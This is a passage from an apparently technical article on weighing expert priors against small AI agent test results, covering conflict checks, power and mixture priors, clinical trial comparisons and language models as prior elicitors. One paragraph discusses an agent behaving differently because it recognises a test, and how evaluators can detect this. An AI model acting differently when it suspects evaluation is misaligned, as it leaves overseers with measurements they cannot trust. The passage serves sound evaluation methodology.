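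Tail probabilities can also fail to distinguish between experts whose predictions differ in precision. Six successes in ten would be the most probable result under Beta(6, 4), Beta(12, 8) and Beta(60, 40), so Evans and Moshonov's check would give 1 for all three, even though the experts behind the last prior made a much more precise prediction. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2017) cites a similar objection by Young and Pettit and uses a different measure.

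That measure is the data agreement criterion, which Bousquet proposed in 2008. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much information is lost when distribution g stands in for distribution f:

KL(f ‖ g) = ∫ f(p) log[f(p)/g(p)] dp

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it becomes large if g gives little weight to values that are plausible under f. The analyst updates a vague benchmark prior with the data and treats the resulting posterior as a summary of what the data show. The criterion is then

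DAC = KL(benchmark posterior ‖ expert prior) / KL(benchmark posterior ‖ benchmark prior)

A score above 1 means the expert prior approximates the data worse than the vague prior does, which counts as disagreement.

With a uniform benchmark, two successes in ten give the posterior Beta(3, 9). Its divergence is 6.27 from the experts' Beta(12, 8) and 0.75 from the uniform prior, so the score, which is the ratio of the two, is 8.4. The threshold of 1 is strict with so few runs, so this score is not necessarily a much clearer sign of conflict than a tail probability of 0.05. Ten runs barely move the uniform prior, which makes the denominator so small that even a modest mismatch with the expert prior exceeds it. Four successes would have scored 2.7, although the experts gave four or fewer a probability of 21%. Any result other than five, six or seven successes scores above 1, so 43% of such tests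 would indicate disagreement even if the experts' prior were exactly right.

Veen and colleagues had more data. They asked directors at a large financial institution to predict the average turnover per professional in the first quarter of 2016. The team had 11 directors. The researchers invited seven at random, and four took part. Each gave a full probability distribution, after a practice round on their own sales team. The actual figures came from 104 professionals. A later version of *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* gives the results, on a scale the researchers transformed to protect business information:

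| Director | Predicted average | Standard deviation | Agreement score | Rank by agreement score | Rank by probability given to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 2.26 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |

Directors 1 and 2 made almost the same prediction, but director 2 was more certain of it and got twice the score. The last column ranks the directors by how probable the data were under their priors, a comparison known as a Bayes factor, and puts director 2 slightly ahead of director 1. The KL divergence gives more weight to the tails of a distribution, so it penalizes overconfidence more.

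The verdicts of agreement and disagreement depended on the benchmark. The researchers had used a uniform distribution from 0 to 5, whose upper limit they admit was somewhat arbitrary. Director 2 moved from disagreement to agreement with all four of the wider benchmarks they tried, and director 3 did so with the two widest. The ranking of the directors didn't change. The criterion is therefore better suited to comparing experts than to deciding whether a prior is acceptable, though with only ten runs even the ranking could depend heavily on chance.

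The Bayes factor is easier to interpret for the agent. A uniform prior gives each of the eleven possible results a probability of 9.1%, while the expert prior gives the observed result, two successes in ten runs, a probability of 2.5%. The result was therefore 3.6 times as probable under the uniform prior. This favours the uniform prior, but not overwhelmingly, because a ten-run test would favour it about 18% of the time even if the expert prior were correct.

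### Testing one part of the prior

The checks so far test the prior as a whole, but the evaluator may want to know whether the experts misjudged one factor. Evans and Moshonov give an example with 20 measurements from a normal distribution whose true mean is 0, where the prior expects a mean of 50. A check on the mean gives 0.002 and a check on the spread gives 0.48, which shows that the problem is in the prior for the mean.

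Nott, Seah and colleagues make such checks more flexible with a method called prior expansion. The analyst embeds the expert prior in a larger family of priors, indexed by a number γ, and sees whether the observed data would become more probable if γ moved away from the value γ₀ that corresponds to the expert prior. The test statistic is the slope of the log probability of the data at that point:

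S = d/dγ log p(data | γ), evaluated at γ = γ₀

The analyst checks whether the slope is unusually steep by simulating many data sets from the expert prior and calculating S for each. The choice of family determines what kind of error the check detects.

One family of priors for the example is Beta(1 + 11γ, 1 + 7γ), which goes from the uniform prior at γ = 0 to the expert prior at γ = 1. The probability of two successes is 9.1% at γ = 0, 3.8% at γ = 0.5 and 2.5% at γ = 1, so this result becomes more probable as the prior gets weaker. Nott and colleagues show that with many runs, a check based on this family is equivalent to Evans and Moshonov's check.

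To examine the length coefficient, the analyst can let γ shift the centre of its prior and leave the rest alone. For a normal prior, the slope is then

(posterior mean of the coefficient − prior mean) / prior variance

so the check asks whether the coefficient moved surprisingly far. In the example, all four estimates moved in step because the ten tasks had the same features. The checks for length, ambiguity, search tools and the baseline would therefore all give the same answer, a lower-tail probability of about 0.03.

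Varying the tasks makes separate checks possible, but these checks need many runs. Suppose the evaluator tests five long and five short tasks that are otherwise alike, and the true penalty for length is −2, twice the −1 that the experts expected. A one-sided check at the 0.05 level would detect the error about 17% of the time with these ten tasks and about 60% of the time with 50 tasks of each kind, using a normal approximation.

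Nott and colleagues compared a targeted check of this kind with an existing test in simulated regressions. Both tested whether the prior behind the LASSO, a method that shrinks small coefficients towards zero, had the right shape. The targeted check sometimes did better when there were fewer coefficients than observations, but it did worse when there were more. Nott and colleagues also warn against adopting whichever prior in the family fits best, because the family is only a tool for finding misfit and any replacement prior would need its own check.

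### What a small test can detect

If the agent's true success rate is 30% or 40%, the experts' expectation of 60% is well off the mark. The chance that a check at the 0.05 level will show this depends on the number of runs and on the definition of a surprising result. The figures below are for Beta(12, 8):

| Runs | How the evaluator measures surprise | Low results that count as a conflict | Chance of detection if the true rate is 30% | Chance of detection if the true rate is 40% |
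|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Either definition | 0 successes | 17% | 8% |
| 10 | Lower tail | 0 to 2 | 38% | 17% |
| 10 | All results no more probable | 0 or 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 30 | Lower tail | 0 to 10 | 73% | 29% |
| 30 | All results no more probable | 0 to 9 | 59% | 18% |

If the true rate is 30%, the expert prior gives a considerably worse estimate than a uniform prior would, but even the more sensitive check would miss the problem in 62% of tests with ten runs. An evaluator who finds no conflict after ten runs therefore can't conclude that the experts were right.

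More runs don't always help. Nott, Wang and colleagues explain that as runs accumulate, this type of check increasingly measures how far into the prior's tails the true value lies. If the true rate is 40%, Evans and Moshonov's total settles at about 0.06, because 40% is just inside the range the experts considered plausible. With enough runs, the total would almost never fall below 0.05, the threshold for reporting a conflict. The lower-tail probability would settle at 0.035, so it would eventually fall below the threshold nearly every time.

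Experts can avoid a conflict by giving a vague prior. With a fixed number of runs, a uniform prior on the success rate gives every possible number of successes the same probability, so no result can contradict it. A panel that passes the check hasn't necessarily made a good prediction.

Other statisticians have proposed many more checks, but *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) concludes that no method seems definitive. An evaluator with ten runs would probably do best to show the observed result on the list of probabilities that the experts approved, and to report both estimates whatever the result of the check.

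### Other explanations for a conflict

A conflict between the experts' prior and the test results may come from a fault in the test, so the evaluator should check the test before reducing the weight of the prior. She should decide on these checks in advance and carry them out whatever the result. If she looks for faults only when the agent does worse than expected, she will tend to correct errors that lowered its score and miss those that raised it.

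A broken test harness, the software that runs the agent and its tools, is often the easiest problem to find. The evaluator can check the logs for an error message shared by several failures, and test the search tools with a simple task that the agent should nearly always complete. Suppose she finds that the search service was down during three of the eight failed runs. Without those runs, the agent succeeded twice in seven attempts. Under the experts' prior, the probability of two or fewer successes in seven is 13%, so the result is no longer very surprising. She has to exclude runs because of the outage and not because of their grade, so she would also have to exclude any successful run that took place while the service was down.

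Grading errors can make a capable agent look weak. If the grader rejects half of all correct solutions, an agent with a true success rate of 60% will pass 30% of its runs on average, and it will get two or fewer passes in 38% of ten-run tests. Someone who doesn't know the original grades should regrade all ten runs. If two of the failures turn out to be successes, the total rises from two to four. The experts gave a 21% probability to four or fewer passes, so most of the conflict disappears.

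The tasks may also be harder than the ones the experts had in mind. To find out, the evaluator can show the ten tasks to experts who haven't seen the results and ask them to estimate the success rate on each. If their estimates average 30%, the panel may have been right about typical long, ambiguous tasks, and the ten in the test may be unusually hard. Drawing new tasks at random from the same pool would help show whether the selection was unlucky, but not whether the whole pool differed from the tasks the experts were asked about.

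A missing interaction is a fault in the regression model. Length and ambiguity might make each other worse, so that the agent copes with either one but not both. The evaluator can check for this by testing the agent on tasks that have only one of the two features. The experts' pseudo-outcomes implied success rates of 80% on short, ambiguous tasks with search tools and 73% on long, clear ones. If the agent comes close to both figures but still fails on long, ambiguous tasks, an interaction is the likely explanation. If it falls short on all three kinds of task, the experts probably overestimated the baseline or the benefit of search tools. In the example, the panel also approved the 60% figure for long, ambiguous tasks, so if there is an interaction, the experts overlooked it too.

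The agent might also behave differently because it recognises the test. In that case, the experts could be right about its performance in ordinary use even if the grades accurately measure its performance in the test. The evaluator can compare results on the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names or an unrealistic file system, and read the transcripts for remarks about being evaluated. A clear difference between the two versions would suggest that these signs affect the agent's behaviour. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that recognising a test has no effect, since the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

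Depending on the explanation, the evaluator can repeat runs affected by an outage, correct the grades, choose new tasks or add an interaction to the model. Discounting the prior would be a mistake in these cases, because it would give the faulty results more influence. For example, suppose the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks when its tools work, but the search service failed throughout the test. Replacing the expert prior with a uniform one would then lower the estimate from 47% to 25%, further from the true rate. Reducing the prior's weight makes sense only when the evaluator has better reason to trust the runs than to trust the experts.

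## Reducing the prior's weight when they disagree

Suppose the evaluator in the example has read the logs, asked a colleague to regrade the runs and found nothing wrong with the test. The agent succeeded in two of ten runs, where the experts had expected about six. She now has better reason to trust the runs than the experts, but the Beta(12, 8) prior has twice the weight of the test and keeps the estimate at 47%. Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017), in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, warn about almost the same case. With ten observations, they consider a prior worth one observation reasonable, but say a prior worth 20 dominates the data. Leaving the experts out, however, would lower the estimate to 25%.

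An evaluator could choose between 47% and 25% by keeping the prior if it passes the conflict check and dropping it if it fails, a rule that clinical statisticians call test-then-pool. In the example, the two versions of the check gave probabilities of 0.0505 and 0.033, so at the 0.05 level the evaluator would report 47% using the first version and 25% using the second. A gradual rule avoids this jump by giving the expert prior a discount weight, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the prior the evaluator keeps.

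### Counting pseudo-outcomes as fractions

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000 for data from earlier studies, is the most direct way to do this. As *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) sets it out, the analyst raises the likelihood L of the earlier data to a power d between 0 and 1:

prior(p) ∝ L(p)^d × starting prior(p)

In the example, the experts' pseudo-outcomes take the place of the earlier data. Beta(12, 8) is the uniform prior plus 11 pseudo-successes and 7 pseudo-failures. Counting each of these as a fraction d of an outcome gives the prior Beta(1 + 11d, 1 + 7d), the same family as in the prior-expansion check, and after two successes in ten the posterior mean is

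(3 + 11d) / (12 + 18d)

| Discount weight d | Prior effective sample size | Posterior mean | Probability of two successes under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 47% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 40% | 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 35% | 5.6% |
| 0 | 2 | 25% | 9.1% |

If the evaluator has a normal prior for each coefficient instead, she divides the variances by d. Half weight would raise the standard deviation of the length coefficient from 0.25 to 0.35. *Adaptive prior weighting in generalized regression* (Held and Sauter, 2016) proposes such a weighting for regression coefficients and notes that statisticians have many ways to measure a conflict but no clear recommendations for responding to one.

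The evaluator still has to choose d. She can fix it before the test, for example at 0.5 if she thinks each pseudo-outcome is half as informative as a real run. This is simple and easy to explain, but a fixed weight doesn't respond to the results. If six runs had succeeded, as the experts expected, she would still have discarded half of the experts' information. Analysts therefore usually report results for a range of weights, as *On the normalized power prior* (2020) notes.

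She can also treat d as unknown and give it a prior of its own. The joint prior is then

prior(p, d) = p^(11d) (1−p)^(7d) / B(1 + 11d, 1 + 7d) × prior(d)

The Beta function B in the denominator is the normalising constant that makes the distribution of p add up to 1 for each value of d. Leaving it out would distort the prior for d. B equals 1 when d is 0 and about 1/605,000 when d is 1, so an evaluator who meant to treat all weights as equally plausible would make full weight about 605,000 times less plausible than zero weight before the first run.

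The size of this distortion is also arbitrary. Multiplying the likelihood by 31,824, the number of orders in which 11 successes and 7 failures can occur, normally makes no difference, but without the normalising constant it would change the factor from 605,000 to 19. *On the normalized power prior* finds that including the constant is crucial for measuring uncertainty correctly. The constant has a simple formula for a Beta prior, but for most regression models the analyst has to approximate it by computer.

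With the constant in place and all values of d equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is 37%. The average value of d falls from 0.50 to 0.39. If six runs had succeeded, it would have risen only to 0.55, so ten runs reveal little about how much to trust the experts. According to *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, d would ideally settle near 0 when the two sources conflict and near 1 when they agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that d cannot settle near 1 even when they agree. In the example, unlimited runs in perfect agreement with the experts would raise the average value of d only to about 0.6.

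A third option is empirical Bayes, which here means choosing the value of d that makes the observed result most probable. That value is 0 (last column of the table), so the evaluator would discard the experts entirely. The chosen weight also changes quickly with the result. It would be about 0.1 after three successes, 0.4 after four and 1 after five, which would raise the estimate from 25% to 36%, 49% and 57%. Each additional success would move the estimate by 8 to 13 points, compared with 8 under the uniform prior. The rule therefore makes estimates from a small test less stable, although the experts were consulted to stabilize them.

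### Mixing the expert prior with a vague one

A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the experts' judgement simply doesn't apply to this agent or these tasks. The evaluator might put 80% of the weight on Beta(12, 8) and 20% on the uniform prior. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as well as the two distributions. If w is the starting weight of the expert prior, its weight after the test is

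w × P(result | expert prior) / [w × P(result | expert prior) + (1 − w) × P(result | vague prior)]

With probabilities of 2.5% under the expert prior and 9.1% under the uniform prior, two successes reduce the expert prior's weight from 0.80 to 0.52. The estimate is the weighted average of 47% and 25%, which is 36%. Six successes would have raised the weight to 0.90, so agreement increases the experts' influence and conflict reduces it:

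| Successes in ten runs | Weight of the expert prior after the test | Estimate from the mixture | Estimate from the full expert prior | Estimate from the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 23% | 43% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 36% | 47% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 46% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 51% | 53% | 42% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 60% | 60% | 58% |

The mixture's 95% interval after two successes runs from 8% to 62%. It is wider than the interval from either prior alone because the evaluator is unsure which prior to believe. The posterior peaks near 46% and has a shoulder around 20%, so she should report the interval and not just the average of 36%.

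The starting weight is a judgement about how often panels like this one are badly wrong. A starting weight of 0.9 would give an estimate of 40%, and 0.5 would give 30%. If the same experts have made earlier predictions, the evaluator can base the weight on their record. Otherwise, the 20% for the vague prior is a convention, although Penn uses the same figure in the worked example for his clinical trial software.

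The choice of vague prior matters just as much, and a vaguer one can give less protection. Suppose the evaluator replaced the uniform prior with a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of 1,000, which favours success rates near 0% or 100%. This prior would give two successes in ten a probability of only 0.02%. The experts' prior gives that result a much higher probability, 2.5%, so its weight would rise from 0.80 to more than 0.99, and the estimate would go back to 47%. A vague prior worth one or two outcomes, such as the uniform prior, is safer.

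### Adding only as much doubt as the conflict check requires

Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2022), in *Avoiding prior–data conflict in regression models via mixture priors*, object to choosing the mixture weight by judgement, which they call "a subjective choice designed to correct a subjective source". They calculate it from the results instead. Their rule gives the vague prior the smallest weight ψ for which the mixture passes the conflict check:

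ψ = the smallest value for which P(results no more probable than the observed one, under the mixture) ≥ α

If the expert prior passes the conflict check on its own, ψ is 0 and the analysis proceeds as it would have without the check.

The calculation is easy in the example because mixing in the uniform prior doesn't change which results are less probable than others. The four results behind the earlier conflict probability of 0.0505 have a total probability of 4/11 under the uniform prior, so under the mixture their total is

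ψ × 4/11 + (1 − ψ) × 0.0505

At the usual threshold of α = 0.05, the expert prior passes, so the rule leaves it unchanged and the estimate is 47%. If only one run had succeeded, the vague prior would have needed a weight of 0.24, and the estimate would have been 22%. The change in a single run's outcome would have moved the estimate by 25 points, three times as far as with the uniform prior.

The threshold also brings back the subjective choice that the rule was meant to remove. Egidi and colleagues describe it as a tuning parameter and use 0.05 in their applications and 0.25 in a simple illustration. Consonni and Egidi (2024), in *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors*, suggest declaring a conflict below 10% "or possibly a smaller value". After two successes in ten, the thresholds give these results:

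| Threshold α | Starting weight of the vague prior | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 47% |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 28% |

An evaluator who picks a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.05 lowers the estimate by 19 points. Readers can more easily understand what it means to give the experts an 80% chance of being roughly right than what a threshold implies. The fixed mixture is therefore easier to defend, even though it looks less objective.

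### Priors with heavier tails

The example's Beta and normal priors pull the posterior away from the data more strongly as the prior and the data move apart. The blog post *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data* gives a simple case. The prior is a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the likelihood is a normal distribution centred on 10 with the same standard deviation. The posterior is then centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A value of 5 is extremely unlikely under either distribution alone, yet the posterior is more concentrated around 5 than either is around its own centre, and the calculation gives no warning of the conflict.

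The reason lies in the shape of the normal curve. The pull of a prior on an estimate θ is the slope of the logarithm of its density. For a normal prior with centre m and standard deviation s, this is

(m − θ) / s²

so the pull doubles whenever the distance doubles. A Student-t distribution looks similar near its centre but has heavier tails, which means that it gives more probability to values far away. With ν degrees of freedom and scale s, its pull is

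(ν + 1)(m − θ) / (νs² + (m − θ)²)

Far from the centre, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so the prior's pull fades. With four degrees of freedom, the pull is strongest two scale units from the centre.

The experts' prior for the total log-odds has a centre of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.48. After two successes in ten runs, the estimated success rate is 46% with a normal prior and 40% with a Student-t prior that has four degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale. The difference is modest because ten runs don't show clearly how far the true rate is from the prior's centre. If the agent succeeded in 20 of 100 runs, the estimates would be 26% and 22%, so the Student-t prior would have little influence left.

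Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, proves results about heavy-tailed priors such as the Student-t for linear regression and explains how the results extend to related models. He distinguishes an expert who is wrong about a coefficient but moderately unsure of it from one who is slightly wrong but far too confident. In the first case, a Student-t prior loses most, but not all, of its influence as the expert's estimate moves further from the data. In the second, the Student-t doesn't help, because it concentrates at the expert's estimate just as a normal prior does.

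Gagnon also studies two distributions that match the normal curve in the middle and differ from it only in the tails. One has tails heavy enough to completely remove the influence of a prior centered in the wrong place. The other has constant tails and can also handle a prior that is much too narrow. These approaches all assume that the model is right and the data are trustworthy, so data from a faulty test will override a heavy-tailed prior just as readily as good data will.

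Ten runs on one type of task can't separate the coefficients, so it is simpler to put the heavy-tailed prior on their total than on each one.

A commensurate prior weakens the expert prior for a more specific reason. It allows for a gap between what the experts judged and what the evaluator tested. The experts may be right about agents of this kind in general, while this agent is better or worse than most. If the gap is normally distributed with variance 1/τ, the prior for the agent's log-odds becomes

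Normal(0.40, 0.2275 + 1/τ)

where 0.2275 is the variance of the experts' own estimate. By the normal approximation that gave 48% with no gap, a gap with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an estimate of 41%, and one with a standard deviation of 1 gives 31%. The evaluator usually doesn't know τ, so she gives it a prior as well. Averaging over different sizes of gap produces heavier tails, and the prior therefore loses influence when the conflict is large. One agent and ten runs say little about τ, however, so its prior largely determines how much the evaluator discounts the experts.

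### How the rules performed in simulated trials

Clinical trial researchers have compared most of these rules. *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) simulated trials that borrow evidence about a drug from an earlier study, usually in adults, to estimate its effect in another group, usually children. The simulations used six real cases, including a diabetes drug, an asthma drug and botox for leg spasticity. The new trial was as large as the earlier study, or a half, a quarter or a sixth as large. The drug's true effect in the new group was the same as the earlier estimate, half as large, or zero.

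The study covered 14 methods in 56 combinations of method and settings. A trial counted as a success if the posterior probability that the drug worked exceeded 97.5%. Without borrowing, this rule wrongly approves an ineffective drug about 2.5% of the time. The table gives the range of this false positive rate across each method's settings, then the squared error as a multiple of the error without borrowing. The last column shows how often the 95% interval contained the truth when the drug had no effect in the new group. All figures except the ranges are medians over cases, trial sizes and settings.

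| Method | False positives | Error, same effect | Error, half the effect | Error, no effect | Coverage, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 2.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Full pooling | 96% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 4% |
| Power prior, fixed weight | 2.5% to 96% | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Power prior, weight has its own prior | 10% to 36% | 0.23 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 78% |
| Power prior, empirical Bayes | 20% | 0.36 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 78% |
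| Robust mixture, fixed weight | 2.5% to 96% | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Mixture, least-weight rule | 36% | 0.09 | 0.75 | 2.21 | 62% |
| Commensurate prior | 3% to 21% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Test-then-pool (test for a difference) | 4% to 38% | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 78% |

Only the commensurate priors reduced the error when the earlier study was relevant without increasing it when there was a conflict. When the study was relevant, they reduced the error by about 30%, compared with 92% for full pooling. Their performance also depended on the prior for τ. A very vague prior led to more borrowing and, at worst, an error about 2.5 times as large as without borrowing.

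The least-weight rule behaved almost like full pooling, because it reduces the prior's weight only when the conflict is severe. Fauvel and colleagues advise against both this rule and the empirical Bayes power prior. They also make a strong case against test-then-pool, which in one setting was 28 percentage points less likely to detect an effective drug than an ordinary test with the same false positive rate.

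Borrowing raised the rate at which the trials detected effective drugs, but mostly because it also raised the false positive rate. When the researchers compared each method with an ordinary test that had the same false positive rate, the detection rates differed by less than one percentage point in 93.6% of comparisons. This is a reason for evaluators not to use a favourable expert prior to clear a pass mark that the runs alone would miss.

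For most methods, borrowing improved the estimate only if the true effect was within about one and a half standard errors of the earlier one. A conflict of that size is hard to detect from the new trial alone. Rules that adjust to a conflict therefore reduce the damage but can't prevent it, because when there are enough new data to show a conflict clearly, borrowing is unnecessary. The limit is similar for the agent. With a true success rate near 50%, one and a half standard errors of a ten-run test is about 24 points. The experts could be wrong by 22 points before their full prior made the estimate worse than the observed rate.

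These simulations are only a rough guide to AI evaluation. The smallest trials had 39 patients in each arm, the priors came from earlier data rather than experts, and most of the analyses relied on normal approximations that would be poor with ten outcomes. For the agent in the example, the typical error of each rule can be calculated exactly by going through all eleven possible results. In percentage points, it is:

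| True success rate | Full expert prior | Power prior, d = 0.5 | Mixture, 80% expert | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27 | 21 | 19 | 12 |
| 30% | 21 | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| 40% | 14 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 50% | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 60% | 5 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 70% | 8 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 80% | 14 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

Both ways of discounting the prior lose a little accuracy when the experts are right and reduce the error when they are wrong. Halving the prior's weight in advance does about as well as the mixture, except when the experts are very far off. This agrees with a surprising finding by Fauvel and colleagues that a fixed power prior was among the most accurate methods at a given false positive rate.

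The mixture represents uncertainty more accurately than the full expert prior. If the true rate is 30%, the 95% interval contains it in only 38% of tests with the full prior, compared with 85% with the mixture and 92% with the uniform prior. If the experts are right and the true rate is 60%, the mixture's interval contains it about 99% of the time.

For an evaluator who has no record of the experts' accuracy, the mixture is probably the best of these rules. It takes one line of arithmetic, its weight is easy to interpret, and a very surprising result can override the experts almost completely. Fauvel and colleagues recommend a lower starting weight for the informative part, only 0.1 to 0.3 in clinical trials. In the example, a weight of 0.3 would give an estimate of 27%.

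### Whether the results count twice

A prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before the test. If the evaluator uses the results to decide how much weight to give the prior, and then updates the reweighted prior on the same results, she seems to be counting them twice.

The objection doesn't apply to every rule. A power prior with a fixed weight uses the results only in the update. So does a mixture with a fixed starting weight, because the change from 0.80 to 0.52 is part of the update. The evaluator stated before the test how much she doubted the experts, and Bayes' rule calculated the new weight from the results. A power prior whose weight has its own prior also uses the results only in the update, as do heavy-tailed and commensurate priors. But empirical Bayes and the least-weight rule do use the results to set the prior.

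Egidi and colleagues (2017) review two defences of such priors. The first, from Andrew Gelman, is that a prior set from the data can approximate a hierarchical model, in which the weight has its own prior. This is a fair description of empirical Bayes, but the approximation treats the estimated weight as known. In the example, the full hierarchical calculation leaves d very uncertain, with an average of 0.39, while empirical Bayes sets it to exactly 0. With so few runs, the evaluator would do better to do the full calculation.

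The second defence is a correction by Darnieder. If the analyst has used some summary T of the data to set the prior, she divides by the probability of that summary:

posterior(p) ∝ P(data | p) × prior(p | T) / P(T | p)

This removes the information she has already used. But the conflict check in the example uses the number of successes, which contains all the information about p in the ten runs, so dividing by the probability of that number would leave nothing to update the prior with. The correction is more useful when the analyst sets the prior from a small part of the information in the data.

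In their 2022 paper, Egidi and colleagues accept that their method may use the data twice, but don't consider this a major concern. They treat a prior as a device that the data can show to be wrong. This is reasonable as long as the evaluator is open about it. Their proposal for extreme cases, re-centring the informative prior on the estimate from the data, is harder to accept. If the evaluator did this with a prior worth 20 outcomes, it would become Beta(4, 16), and the posterior would be Beta(6, 24). Ten runs would count as thirty, and the experts would appear to have confirmed a result they didn't expect.

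Choosing a rule after seeing the results is a more serious problem than the double counting within any one rule. The methods in this section give estimates from 25% to 47% for the same ten runs, so an evaluator who tries several can pick the one that best supports the conclusion she prefers. Before the first run, she should write down the expert prior, the vague prior, the rule and its weight. If the rule involves a conflict check, she should also record the threshold, the definition of a surprising result and the rule for stopping the test. She can still change the analysis later, for instance if she finds an unexpected fault in the logs, but she should then report the planned analysis alongside the new one.

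### A sensitivity table for the decision

Estimates matter mainly because somebody has to act on them. Suppose a company will restrict access to the agent if it is likely enough to succeed on more than half of tasks of this kind. The evaluator can show how the answer depends on the treatment of the experts:

| Treatment of the expert prior | Estimated success rate | 95% interval | Probability that the agent succeeds on over half of such tasks |
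|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 47% | 29% to 64% | 0.36 |
| Student-t, four degrees of freedom | 40% | 15% to 62% | 0.23 |
| Mixture, 80% expert | 36% | 8% to 62% | 0.20 |
| Power prior, d = 0.5 | 40% | 21% to 62% | 0.19 |
| Power prior, all weights equally plausible | 37% | 12% to 61% | 0.15 |
| No weight (uniform prior) | 25% | 6% to 52% | 0.03 |

If the company restricts the agent only when this probability exceeds 0.5, it can leave access open whichever row it uses. With a limit of 0.1, it would restrict the agent under every analysis except the uniform prior, which gives the experts no weight. With a limit of 0.25, it would restrict the agent only if the experts' prior keeps its full weight.

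When the rows lead to different decisions, running more tasks helps more than debating the prior further. If the evaluator ran ten more tasks of the same kind and again saw two successes, the probability would fall to about 0.10 with the full prior, 0.03 with the mixture and 0.004 with the uniform prior, all well below 0.25. If she can't run more, the company has to decide openly how much it trusts the experts. It should also consider which mistake would be worse, since restricting a harmless agent may do much less harm than releasing a dangerous one.

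According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in 2026 asking clinical trial sponsors to show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable priors. His software compiles the prior, the conflict checks and the sensitivity analysis into a single document. He also recalls a common practice of presenting results under an enthusiastic and a sceptical prior alongside the main one. An evaluator could do this with the priors of the panel's most optimistic and most pessimistic members.

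AI evaluation has no such requirement yet, but a reader can check a result of this kind only if the report includes:

- the number of successes and runs, how the evaluator chose the tasks, and when she decided to stop
- the expert prior, the date she recorded it, who the experts were and how she combined their answers
- the prior effective sample size, next to the number of real runs
- the probability of the observed result under the expert prior, and the definition of surprise behind it
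- any faults she found in the test, and what she did about them
- the discounting rule, its weight or threshold, the vague prior, and whether she fixed them before the test
- the estimate and the decision under the full expert prior, the discounted prior and no expert prior

The raw count is the most useful item to other researchers and the easiest to leave out. Researchers who distrust the panel can start again from two successes in ten, but they can't recover that count from an estimate of 36% alone.

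## Using a language model as the expert

The methods so far have assumed a panel of people, which is slow to use. In the ransomware study described earlier, one scenario took about 50 estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues had nine scenarios, which needed thousands of estimates, so they also asked a language model. A model answers within minutes, needs only a few calls, and can answer the same question a hundred times.

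### Asking for a mean and a standard deviation

Zou and Liu use one fixed prompt. In it, they tell the model that it is an expert statistician who can't see the data, describe the dataset, and list the factors with a line of explanation for each. The model replies with a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for every coefficient, then repeats the numbers in machine-readable form. For the agent in the example, the evaluator would describe the test and give length, ambiguity and search tools as the factors. If the model gave the length coefficient a mean of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, those numbers would enter the regression exactly as the panel's did.

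AutoElicit (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) asks for the same numbers under 100 automatic rephrasings of the task and combines the answers into a mixture, which is a linear pool with the rephrasings in place of experts. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) write in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* that priors made this way can beat uninformative ones and substantially reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs. Their own method asks only for the coefficients, many times over, and takes the standard deviations from the spread of the answers.

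Zou and Liu had doubts about the earlier evidence for such priors. Researchers had sometimes built test data whose true coefficients were close to what an expert or a language model would guess. The standard real datasets appear in hundreds of tutorials, so a model might remember the answers. To their knowledge, no earlier study had compared these priors with good conventional ones while controlling for memorization.

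### How the priors did against conventional ones

Their audit used two models, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, on six prediction problems. One problem used 1,434 house sales in New York City from May and June 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the records. In another, the researchers drew the true coefficients at random, so no knowledge could help and a confident prior could only do harm.

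For each problem, the researchers repeatedly fitted a regression to a small random sample and measured its errors on other rows. The conventional priors were all centred on zero. Some had a fixed width, while others took their width from the sample, which makes them harder to beat than a flat prior. With 20 training rows, the language models' priors changed the prediction error as follows:

| Problem | Model that supplied the prior | Change in error |
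|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | Gemini | −5.8% |
| California housing, simulated prices | Claude | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | Claude | −0.8% |
| California housing, real prices | Claude | +25.1% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Claude | −11.5% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Gemini | +15.9% |
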